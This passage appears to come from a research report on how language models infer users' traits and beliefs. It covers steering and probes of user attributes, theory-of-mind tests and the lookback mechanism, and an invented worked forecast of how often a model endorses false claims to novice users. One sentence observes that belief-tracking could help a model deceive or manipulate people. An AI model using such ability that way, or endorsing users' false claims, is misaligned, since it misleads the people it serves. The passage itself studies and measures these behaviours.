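$$v_{AB}\approx \alpha v_A+\beta v_B$$

For race and gender in Llama, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, where exact addition would give 1 for both. Across all models and pairs of attributes, the sum reproduced the combined change with an average score of 0.65 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.44 when using only one attribute. The activations therefore contained some information from both clues.

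With both clues present, the recommendations, as measured by their plot summaries, changed 28 to 38 per cent less than the sum of the changes from each clue alone. If one clue moved the measure by 0.3 and the other by 0.2, the two together would move it by 0.31 to 0.36 instead of 0.5. A forecaster who tests clues separately and adds the results would therefore overestimate the change, at least for films. The activations and the plot summaries are on different scales, so the experiment doesn't show where in the model the combined effect shrinks.

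### Removing one attribute's influence

Yan and colleagues then tried to stop the clues from affecting the recommendations. For each attribute, they averaged the changes in activations across conversations and removed the part shared with the other attribute. They then altered the model's activations along the resulting direction $\hat v$:

$$h'=(I-\alpha\,\hat v\hat v^{\top})\,h$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ deletes the component of $h$ along $\hat v$. The strongest setting, $\alpha=5$, multiplies that component by $-4$, so results there show the effect of a strong push in the opposite direction rather than the effect of removing information.

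At this strength, the share of race-associated films in Qwen3-8B's answers fell by 0.128 in conversations with clues to race and age. A random direction of the same size changed it by only 0.001. Altering the activations also worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased the effect. General ability declined little, with scores on the MMLU knowledge test falling by at most 2.8 points.

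The researchers also checked whether they could remove one attribute's influence without affecting another's. They tested 18 cases across three models and three pairs of attributes. Content associated with the targeted attribute fell significantly in seven cases, and content associated with the other attribute stayed the same in only three of those. This count favours the method, because for each case they reported the intervention strength that reduced the targeted content most. In Mistral-7B, removing gender lowered the share of gender-associated films by 0.169 and barely changed the share associated with race. In Qwen3-8B, removing race lowered the race-associated share by 0.130 but also lowered the age-associated share by 0.104.

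These results give developers a reason to measure every attribute after changing one. Some adaptations are worth keeping, such as recommending suitable films to children.

### Distilling what the model assumes

A direction that is good for reading an attribute may be poor for changing it. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, therefore trained one small representation to do both. They defined 13 user attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and trust in AI, and asked a model multiple-choice questions about each user. They varied the order of the options and averaged the probabilities across orderings to get $b_a(c)$, which represents what the model assumes about attribute $a$ after conversation $c$.

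The method uses two copies of the same model, both frozen during training. One copy, the teacher, reads the conversation. The other, the student, receives only a question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. The student has to answer as the original model did after reading the conversation, but it gets information about the conversation only from the teacher, through a bottleneck of 128 numbers.

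A matrix $A$ compresses the teacher's 4,096 activations at the last token of the conversation into these 128 numbers. A second matrix $B$ adds them to the student's activations:

$$v_{\text{user}}=A\,h_{\text{teacher}}\qquad\qquad h'_{\text{student}}=h_{\text{student}}+B\,v_{\text{user}}$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, so as to minimise the average of

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(b_a(c)\,\|\,\hat b_a(c)\big)$$

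where $\hat b_a(c)$ is the student's answer and KL measures how far it departs from the original. If the original model gives "low income" a probability of 0.7, for example, the student should give it about 0.7 without having read the conversation. Holmov and colleagues trained on about 50,000 real chats and adversarial prompts, with no labels from people.

To change an assumption, they subtracted the average vector for one value, such as "male", from the average for another, such as "female", and added the difference through $B$. They compared this with random directions and with ordinary steering, which uses the difference between average activations without compression. The table gives the percentage of the model's multiple-choice answers about the user that changed to the chosen value.

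| Model | Distilled user vector | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 | 38 | 27 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44 | 21 | 15 |

The distilled vector did best in every model, but the result was much stronger for Llama than for the other two. For Qwen, random pushes alone changed more than a quarter of the answers. Replacing the trained matrix $B$ with a random one usually weakened the effect, in 85 of 86 comparisons for Llama and 62 of 86 for Qwen. The effect therefore depends on both the information and where the trained matrix writes it.

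When the researchers steered one attribute in Llama, answers about the other 12 also flipped, 37 per cent of the time on average. Some of this may be reasonable inference, since a model that takes a user to be richer may also take them to be more educated. But if a steered model gives different advice, researchers can't attribute the difference to the chosen attribute alone.

The 78 per cent figure concerns what the model assumes when asked about the user, which is also what the training optimised, so it doesn't mean that 78 per cent of recommendations or explanations would change. Holmov and colleagues give examples of changes in ordinary answers, including a different main character in a story and cheaper travel suggestions after they lowered the model's estimate of the user's income. They also found that a model's estimate of the user's intent influences whether it refuses a request.

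### Stated clues and natural ones

Much research on user models relies on statements such as "I don't have much money", because the researcher then knows exactly what the user has revealed. Holmov and colleagues placed such statements in front of ordinary requests, trained probes on the resulting activations, and tested whether the probes also work on natural conversations. The score below averages performance over all values of an attribute, with 1 for perfect answers and about 0.34 for guessing.

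In Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on new requests with stated clues but 0.43 at predicting the model's assumptions in natural conversations. The drop was almost the same in the other two models. Probes trained on natural conversations did worse on stated clues (0.72 for Llama) but still scored 0.70 on natural conversations.

Part of the fall may come from the test. The test requests were new, but training and testing used the same four phrasings for each attribute value, so a probe could score 0.99 by recognising a few sentences. The target also changed from what a user had said to what the model answered about the user. Even so, 0.43 is close to guessing, and a developer who trained a monitor on stated clues would miss most of what these models assume in real chats.

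This also affects causal tests, because a direction found from users' explicit statements about themselves may change answers when a researcher adds it to the model's activations, yet hardly vary when users reveal themselves in passing. The earlier tests of different clues showed the same problem in the model's answers, which explicit statements changed more often than real conversations did.

### Small open models and closed frontier models

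There is good evidence that activations related to the user affect some answers in open models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. Altering a race-related direction changed film recommendations far more than altering a random one. Training a model to transfer its assumptions produced a much more effective direction than ordinary steering did. A developer of such a model should expect its assumptions about users to affect its answers unless tests on the relevant task show otherwise.

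The evidence doesn't show that these models have one self-contained user model. Altering one attribute often changes others, and topics can influence an answer without any guess about the person. A forecaster also can't infer from a flip rate how often real users will get different advice, because that depends on how strongly natural clues move the activations and how the answer responds to changes of that size.

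Closed frontier models are harder to study because outsiders can't read or edit their activations. Outsiders can add a clue and measure its total effect on the answer, but they can't split that effect into direct and indirect parts. Testing several unrelated clues to the same attribute helps a little, because if they all changed the answer in the same way, a shared guess about the user would be a plausible cause. Tonneau and colleagues found that different clues to the same race often had different effects in GPT-5.2, so a single race variable is unlikely to explain them all.

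Findings from small models may not carry over to larger ones, and the three models Holmov and colleagues studied had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. There is some sign that these models share a common structure, since Holmov and colleagues could convert user vectors from one model to another. The receiving model's probe then gave the source model's assumption 53 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random conversion.

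Post-training may also change which guesses affect an answer. In the informal 2026 test of frontier models described earlier, Gemini's advice to apparently rich and poor users differed by about 2 per cent. The same tester had previously steered three small open models towards higher socioeconomic status, and their salary recommendations rose by 141 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one comes from clues in a conversation and the other from editing activations. Gemini's estimate of the users' incomes may not have affected its advice, or the clues may have moved the relevant activations much less than steering would. Google could tell which explanation is right by running a mediation test on its own model, but outsiders can't.

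## Testing whether a model tracks what other agents know and believe

The right answer can depend on what a user knows as well as on who the user is. Suppose a user wants to delete the older of two files and gives a coding assistant its name, unaware that a colleague has swapped the two files' names. The assistant has read about the swap in the project log. If it keeps track of what the user knows, it can warn them. Otherwise, it may delete the wrong file.

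Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. Researchers have mostly tested language models for this ability with short stories about invented characters.

### A cat, a basket and a box

In a false-belief test, a character believes something that the reader knows is false. In one story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. The reader must predict where John will look for the cat when he comes home.

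The cat is in the box, but John last saw it in the basket and nobody has told him it was moved, so he will look in the basket. If a model is asked where John will look and answers "box", it has given the cat's location instead of John's belief about it. To answer correctly for the right reason, it has to track the cat's location and John's belief separately.

Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 this story in 2023, and the model assigned "basket" a probability of 98 per cent. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reports that Kosinski compared the best models of the time to nine-year-old children. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the study's hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks for the study, so that models could not rely on memorised stories. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large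 language models* (2025) recounts that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks in the version published in 2024, about as many as six-year-olds.

Ullman changed Kosinski's stories slightly, in ways that should have changed the answer. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. In each of Ullman's versions she has no good reason to believe this, but GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate".

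| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Original | 99 |
| The bag is transparent | 95 |
| Sam cannot read | 98 |
| A friend she believes has told her it contains popcorn | 97 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 |

In the story about the cat, Ullman also asked where Mark thinks the cat is. Mark had moved it to the box himself, but GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99 per cent.

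*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight variations that the model failed. Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. Both results are useful for forecasting, because Kosinski's average estimates how a model will do on similar stories and Ullman's variations show that the estimate doesn't extend to altered ones.

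The failures may have come from a gap in common sense rather than an inability to track beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story step by step and found that models often missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it.

### Shortcuts that a test has to exclude

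A model can pass a false-belief test without tracking anyone's belief. A well-designed test blocks at least these shortcuts:

| Shortcut | How to exclude it |
|---|---|
| Recalling a familiar story | Write new stories, and include changes that reverse the answer |
| Always naming the original location | Add a version in which the character watches the move, and require both answers to be right |
| Naming the place mentioned first or last | Vary the order in which the story mentions the places |
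| Reacting to the word "thinks" | Also ask where the character will look |

True-belief stories, in which the character watches the move, can also be used to check whether a model understands the story at all, as *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) does. The test also needs answers that people agree on. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding that 26 per cent of benchmark items get less than 50 per cent agreement from people.

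Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, applied most of these controls to 41 openly available models. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, varying whether the character saw the move, which place came first, which came last, and whether the final sentence was about what the character thinks or where he looks. They scored each model by

$$\log p(\text{original place}) - \log p(\text{new place})$$

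which should be positive if the character missed the move and negative if he saw it.

Only 14 of the models responded reliably to what the character had seen. The best were right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the sentence contained "thinks", so a test that always uses that word will overstate how well a model tracks false beliefs. The models were small and mostly old, so these scores are weak evidence about current frontier models.

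### Tests in which the model has to act

Other tests are harder to pass by recognising a familiar plot. ExploreToM, a program from 2024, searches for stories in which beliefs are hard to follow. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on these stories, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o-mini had to choose a fitting action in a simulated scene and did poorly whether or not the task involved beliefs about other people's beliefs.

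*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game instead. Two players, each run by a language model, are given the same four words and a profession each. They have to pick the same word without communicating. In an invented example, one player is a nurse, the other is a pilot, and the words are "needle", "runway", "uniform" and "house". The instructions tell both players who knows what.

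- If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "uniform", which fits both.
- If the nurse knows that her partner is a pilot but the pilot knows nothing about her, they should choose "runway". The pilot can't aim for a word that suits a nurse, and the nurse knows this.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "house", which is related to neither.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. In the third, it did poorly unless it was prompted to consider what its partner knew. Most of the other 13 models succeeded in only 20 to 30 per cent of games in the second condition, usually because the informed player didn't account for what the other player didn't know. In the third, their success rates were mostly 10 to 30 per cent with the prompt about the partner's knowledge, and they almost always failed without it.

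The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others is large, but the test had only ten scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them. This may have helped it if the scenarios favored the words it tends to choose as the obvious meeting point. Twelve of the other models were open models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the study can't show how frontier models from other companies would do.

### Probes for two points of view

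In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for characters' beliefs in the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The ending specifies whether Noor saw the swap. The researchers then added a statement about the pitcher and labelled both whether it was true and whether Noor would believe it.

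| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | True in fact | True according to Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Yes | oat milk | no | no |
| No | almond milk | yes | no |
| No | oat milk | no | yes |

They trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. On most heads, they did no better than guessing at whether the character would believe it, but probes on one group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate.

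A classifier that weighs each word separately could not do this, because the word "not" makes one statement true for Noor and the other false. This design is therefore harder for a text baseline to solve than the dashboard's invented conversations were. But a simple program could still fill in Noor's column by checking whether the story's last sentence contains "not" and whether the statement names the original milk or the replacement. The heads may encode only that combination, in which case they would not track Noor's belief if she heard about the swap from a friend.

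Zhu and colleagues then steered the models toward the pattern for "true according to the character but false in fact". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Mistral and another small model, DeepSeek-7B. The last column counts stories where the model got both versions right.

| Model and steering | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
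| Mistral, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek, belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering greatly improved Mistral's ability to tell the two versions apart. It also helped DeepSeek get many more false-belief stories right, but DeepSeek's score for both versions was no better than with random steering. Steering seems mainly to have made DeepSeek answer as if characters had missed the change, whether or not they had.

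### The lookback mechanism

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the computation a language model uses to get from a story to an answer about what a character believes. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". When asked the same about Bob, it should answer "unknown", unless the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions.

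The main experiments used Llama-3-70B, which answered more than 90 per cent of such questions correctly. The mechanism for the question about Carla's cup has four steps.

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup beside the drink's own mark. This ties the three together.
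3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks travel to the last token of the prompt. The model matches them with the marks stored at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's mark, "second drink", but not yet the word itself.
4. It matches "second drink" with the same mark at "coffee", retrieves the word and outputs it.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks, because a later token retrieves information from an earlier one by matching two copies of the same mark. Attention heads do the matching. The weight that a head at token $t$ gives to an earlier token $s$ is proportional to

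$$\exp\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where the head computes $q_t$ from the activations at the later token and $k_s$ from those at the earlier one, and $d$ is the length of both lists. If the fraction is 4 for "coffee" and 0 for "beer", for example, "coffee" gets about 55 times as much weight.

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activations at the last token of that prompt into the original run. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activations already contained the answer word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original one. This is the expected result if the copied activations meant "first drink".

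In another experiment, the researchers swapped the marks on the characters and containers. The model mostly gave the same answer, because the copies of those marks at the drinks and in the question changed together and still matched. When the researchers kept the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the question's copies changed, the model named the other drink.

If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model needs a further lookback. The sentence about observation gets its own mark, which later tokens use to retrieve information about Carla. Copying that sentence's activations from a story in which Bob can see her changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only at layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations at the question worked only after layer 31. In between, the researchers had to copy both, which again suggests two marks that must match. They aren't certain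 what this lookback retrieves, but it is probably Carla's mark.

The same experiments gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, so the evidence for the mechanism on these stories is good, but the stories are very narrow. The prompt states the rule that characters know only what they do or observe. Each container is filled once, so a character can lack a belief but never holds a false one. The question about Carla's cup would have the same answer without the word "believe", so the first four steps may be a general way of looking up facts. Only the lookback for observation is specifically about what one character knows of another's actions.

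Prakash and colleagues found preliminary signs that Llama-3-70B uses the same steps in stories like Noor's, where characters hold false beliefs. But the marks lay in different parts of the activation space, so a detector built on one set of stories might fail on the other. In stories with three characters, all three models did well when no character could observe another, but none did so consistently when the story specified who could observe whom. The researchers analysed only questions that the models had answered correctly, so their results don't show what goes wrong when a model makes a mistake.

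### Letting the model write the user's next message

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, tested whether a model can continue a conversation from the user's side. In their method, user-turn generation, a model answers a question, then the researchers add the marker that opens the user's turn and the same model keeps writing. Another language model judges whether the new message follows from the conversation, and repeating the original question does not count. In one genuine follow-up, after GLM-4.7 had written a short and a long cover letter, it replied as the user that the short one was still too long and needed more cutting.

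They tested 11 open models: eight Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, two gpt-oss models from OpenAI, and GLM-4.7. The table gives results for six of them on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one.

| Model | Correct answers (per cent) | Follow-ups at temperature 0 (per cent) | Follow-ups at temperature 1 (per cent) |
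|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.8 | 0.8 | 18.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 15.2 |

Accuracy more than doubled within the Qwen family, but the rate of follow-ups at temperature zero stayed near zero. The gpt-oss models were less accurate than the largest Qwen model on a set of very hard science questions, but they wrote follow-ups in 17 to 21 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent for the Qwen model. When the models failed, Qwen models usually repeated the user's question, gpt-oss models repeated the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 most often kept planning as if it were still the assistant.

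The measure responds to the conversation in at least some models. When the researchers cut off the end of a GSM8K answer, GLM-4.7's follow-up rate rose from 1 to 55 per cent, often because a request to finish the answer was the obvious next message. Qwen3.5-27B's rate stayed at zero. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 90.5 per cent of messages.

A low score on what Shekkizhar and colleagues call interaction awareness doesn't show that a language model has no picture of the user. Many training conversations may contain only one question and one answer, which would make a new question the most likely text after the marker. Training a small Qwen model on longer conversations raised its rate of follow-ups on an instruction-following test from 1 to 48 per cent, though it became much worse at mathematics. A high score is also limited evidence, because a message can fit the conversation without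 being what this particular user would write.

### From characters in stories to the model's own user

A model that can state what someone believes may still fail to use that information. Shekkizhar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues in which leading models were right more than 95 per cent of the time about what a character knew, but less than 50 per cent of the time about what the character would do. In results that Zhu and colleagues list for false-belief stories, GPT-4 answered 98 per cent of the questions about beliefs correctly but 81 per cent of those about actions, while Claude 2 fell from 75 to 36 per cent. These models are old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

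The gap matters for forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly works out that a user is missing some information in 90 per cent of cases. It warns the user in 40 per cent of those cases, and in 10 per cent of the cases where it has not worked this out. The overall rate of warnings is

$$0.9\times0.4 + 0.1\times0.1 = 0.37$$

The model's capability to track beliefs is different from its propensity to warn people. A forecaster who expected it to give warnings 90 per cent of the time because it scored 90 per cent on stories would be badly wrong. Prakash and colleagues point out that the same capability could also help a model deceive or manipulate someone.

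If a model tracks beliefs, we have reason to expect it to behave differently when only the user's knowledge changes. None of the experiments described here tested this directly. The stories are about other people, the word game has a partner but nobody asking for help, and user-turn generation doesn't vary what the user knows. So they don't show that success in stories carries over to how a model treats its own user.

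A developer could check this with a matched-clue test about the two files. In one version of the conversation, the user mentions having read about the swap, and in the other, the user has been away. A model that tracks and acts on what its user knows should warn the second user much more often than the first.

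## A worked forecast when behaviour depends on the user

This example and its numbers are invented. A team wants to forecast how often a new model will endorse false claims after its release. The team uses deployment simulation, replaying 100,000 turns from conversations with the current model and grading the new model's replies. It also records whether the new model treats each user as an expert or a novice in the subject.

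| User treated as | Replayed turns | Failures | Failures per 100,000 | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90,000 | 9 | 10 | 4.6 to 19 |
| Novice | 10,000 | 20 | 200 | 122 to 309 |
| Either | 100,000 | 29 | 29 | 19 to 42 |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number of failures among novices were 12.2, the team would see 20 or more only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 30.9, they would see 20 or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. Dividing 12.2 and 30.9 by 10,000 turns gives limits of 122 and 309 failures per 100,000 turns.

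The company is about to offer the model to schools, so the team expects novices to grow from 10 to 30 per cent of traffic. If $s_g$ is the future share of group $g$ and $r_g$ its failure rate, the forecast is

$$r = \sum_g s_g r_g = 0.7\times10 + 0.3\times200 = 67 \text{ per } 100{,}000$$

A team that kept only the pooled rate would have forecast 29, too low by a factor of 2.3, even though the model has not changed. The team's interval of 19 to 42 would also have missed the new rate. Replaying more conversations with the old mix of users would only have narrowed that interval around 29.

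Statisticians call this kind of reweighting poststratification. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) describes its usual purpose as correcting for known differences between a sample and a population. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, tested a similar calculation on language models. One model solved arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solution, and Reitich measured how often this corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one at each of five levels of complexity. When the mix of levels changed, separate rates for each level predicted accuracy better on average than pooled rates. On school mathematics problems, easily observed features of the wording explained little of the variation, so grouping problems by those features would have helped less.

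### How uncertain the forecast is

Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, point out that no exact interval is known for a reweighted rate. Public health statisticians have this problem when they adjust death rates for age, and they use approximations. Morris, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of stability of directly standardized rates for sparse data*, recommend one that stretches the exact interval for the total count. If group $g$ has $K_g$ failures in $n_g$ turns, and the exact interval for the total $K$ runs from $K_L$ to $K_U$, the limits are

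$$r + \sqrt{\frac{V}{K}}\,(K_L-K) \quad\text{and}\quad r + \sqrt{\frac{V}{K}}\,(K_U-K), \qquad V=\sum_g\left(\frac{s_g}{n_g}\right)^2K_g$$

Here $K$ is 29, its exact interval is 19.4 to 41.6, and the standard error $\sqrt V$ is 13.6 per 100,000. The forecast of 67 therefore has an interval of about 43 to 99. A more cautious method from Talih and colleagues' comparison gives 43 to 100.

This interval accounts for chance in the replay but treats the 30 per cent share of novices as certain. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which uses poststratification to estimate how much of the web is machine-written, lists a known population among the method's assumptions, but the team has to guess its future mix of users. Each percentage point of novices adds 1.9 to the forecast, so a share of 20 per cent would give 48 and a share of 40 per cent would give 86. The team should report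 these figures alongside the main forecast.

### Defining a failure before counting

The team should decide what counts as endorsing a false claim before it grades the replay, because anyone who has seen the counts can change them by adjusting the definition. If a user writes that antibiotics cure flu and asks what dose to take, a reply that only gives a dose accepts the claim without repeating it. The team has to decide whether that counts as endorsement, and whether agreement in a role-play does. It can find such cases by reading other old conversations.

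It also has to check the grader. If an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it will produce about nine false alarms among the 90,000 expert turns, which could account for every failure in that group. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a grader's error rates by comparing its labels with people's. If $f$ is the share of harmless replies that the grader flags and $d$ is the share of real failures that it catches, the corrected rate is

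$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{flagged}}-f}{d-f}$$

With $f$ at one in 10,000 and $d$ at 80 per cent, the novice rate would rise from 200 to about 238 and the expert rate would fall to zero. With so few failures, people can read all 29 flagged replies. To find out how many failures the grader misses, they also need to read replies it did not flag, or test it on known failures. The rest of this example assumes they have made both checks and that the counts in the table are correct.

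### Grouping users by what the model infers

The table groups users by how the model treats them, whatever their real expertise. The model may give an answer meant for a novice to a doctor who writes casually about her own field, or one meant for an expert to a student who has picked up the jargon. If the team sorted users by real expertise instead, each group would include people the model treats differently, and the group's failure rate would change whenever the model became better or worse at judging expertise.

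The team can assign each user to an inferred group using the model's revealed belief about how much that user knows. A probe would take less compute for 100,000 turns, but the team should first check it against revealed beliefs on a sample. The team should not use the graded reply itself to sort users. If endorsing a false claim counted as a sign that the model took the user for a novice, the inferred novices would have a higher failure rate by definition.

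The future share of novices must be the share of users the model will treat as novices. Suppose 30 per cent of future users are novices and the rest are experts, and the model classifies 80 per cent of the novices and 5 per cent of the experts as novices. It will then treat $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.05$, or 27.5 per cent, of users as novices, and the forecast falls from 67 to 62. The team therefore needs to know how the model will classify future users, as well as having market research about who will sign up.

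### When a group is too small

The precision of a group's failure rate depends more on the number of failures than on the number of turns. The CDC, the American public health agency, gives the relative standard error of a rate based on $K$ events as $1/\sqrt K$ in its standards for death rates. By this formula, the error is 33 per cent for the experts' nine failures and 22 per cent for the novices' 20, even though the experts had nine times as many turns.

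Talih and colleagues report that the American statistical office they studied withheld or flagged rates based on fewer than 20 deaths. Morris and colleagues advise against giving any reweighted rate when there are fewer than 10 events in total. The expert rate alone would fail the stricter threshold of 20, but this matters little because experts contribute only 7 of the forecast's 67. Even if the true expert rate were 19, the forecast would rise only to about 73.

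If a group is small, the best remedy is usually to replay more of its conversations. With another 30,000 novice turns and the same failure rate, the standard error of the forecast would fall from 13.6 to 7.1. Another 90,000 expert turns would reduce it only to 13.5. Replaying extra novice turns doesn't bias the forecast, because the weights come from expected traffic, not from the replay.

Dividing users into finer groups can quickly leave too little data in each. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) reports that dividing invented people by single years of age left 25 groups empty. If the team separated teenagers from other novices and found no failures in 500 teenage turns, it could not forecast a failure rate of zero, because the usual upper limit of $3/n$ would be 600 per 100,000, three times the rate for novices as a whole.

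If there are no more teenage conversations to replay, the team can pull the estimate towards the novice average $r_0$:

$$\tilde r = \frac{K+m\,r_0}{n+m}$$

Setting $m$ to 2,000 gives the average as much weight as 2,000 observed turns, and the teenage estimate becomes 160 per 100,000. The team has to justify $m$, ideally from how much similar groups have differed in the past. *Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020) uses a more elaborate model to smooth estimates for 700 groups of voters in Belarus. Smoothing assumes that a small group resembles its neighbours, so it can hide a group that the language model treats unusually.

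### When the evidence disagrees

The forecast itself should use failure rates measured in replies. Activations and self-reports can only suggest what to test next. Four disagreements are likely:

| What the team finds | Possible explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Novices have more failures in the replay, but the matched-clue test finds no difference | Novices make more false claims | Keep the group rates, but don't attribute the gap to the model's guess about users |
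| The matched-clue test finds a difference, but the probe reads both users alike | The wording affects the reply directly, or the probe misses these clues | Group turns by type of clue |
| The probe separates the users, but their replies fail equally often | The model doesn't use the information here, or there are too few failures to tell | Test more turns before forecasting a difference |
| The model predicts that it will never fail, but the replay finds 29 failures | The self-report is wrong | Use the measured rates |

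The first case is easy to misread because the twentyfold difference in failures per turn could come entirely from what users wrote. Suppose experts make a false claim in one turn in 1,000 and novices in one turn in 50. Experts would then have made 90 false claims and novices 200, and the model endorsed 9 and 20 of them, which is 10 per cent for both groups. The forecast of 67 would still hold if new novices made false claims as often as the earlier ones, but training the model to treat experts and novices alike would not reduce it.

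### When new users give new clues

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that reweighting is exact if the chance of each outcome stays the same within each kind of case and the old data cover every kind that will occur. The schools in this example could violate the second condition. The school version of the product adds a note telling the model that the user is a pupil. No replayed conversation contained such a note, and novices revealed themselves through their questions instead.

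If these pupils make up 20 per cent of traffic and familiar novices stay at 10 per cent, the rate is

$$0.7\times10+0.1\times200+0.2\times u = 27+0.2u$$

where $u$ is the unknown failure rate with the note. The forecast of 67 assumes that $u$ is 200. If the note makes the model so eager to encourage pupils that $u$ is 1,000, the overall rate is 227, more than three times the forecast and far above the interval's upper limit of 99. If the note makes the model check claims more carefully and $u$ is 20, the rate is 31. Calling both groups "novices" made an untested situation look like a tested one.

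$u$ probably differs from 200, because in earlier experiments different clues to the same attribute often changed answers in different ways. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) also found that natural changes in users' prompts were associated with worse performance after deployment.

A small test would help more than further analysis of the old data. The team could add the note to 2,000 novice conversations and replay them. If none failed, the upper limit for $u$ would be about 150 and the overall rate would probably be below 57. If 20 failed, the estimate of $u$ would be 1,000. Real pupils might write differently from the novices in those conversations, so the team should repeat the measurement soon after launch.

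### Recording and scoring the forecast

Before the release, the team should file a dated record with these contents:

1. The version of the model, its standing instructions and the tools it can use.
2. The definition of a failure, the grader's instructions and its measured error rates.
3. The method for sorting users, with the turns and failures in each group.
4. The expected share of each group and the reason for expecting it.
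5. The forecast with its interval, and the forecasts for other shares.
6. A simple forecast to compare it with, such as the current model's group rates under the same expected traffic.
7. The dates of the later measurement, the number of turns to grade and the scoring rule.
8. Situations the forecast doesn't cover, such as the note about pupils.

Williams and colleagues set most of the corresponding details for GPT-5.4. They chose to measure the real rates from 7 to 21 days after release. When they revised their forecasts, they left the list of behaviours, the measurement period and the scoring rule unchanged.

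They also published results for each version of the forecasts. For the comparison with the Challenging Prompts, they calculated the probability that the simulation would do at least as well as it did by chance if the two methods were equally good. This probability was 13 per cent for the March forecasts, 0.6 per cent for the April ones and 4.7 per cent after they corrected errors. A reader who saw only the April figure would have been too confident in the method.

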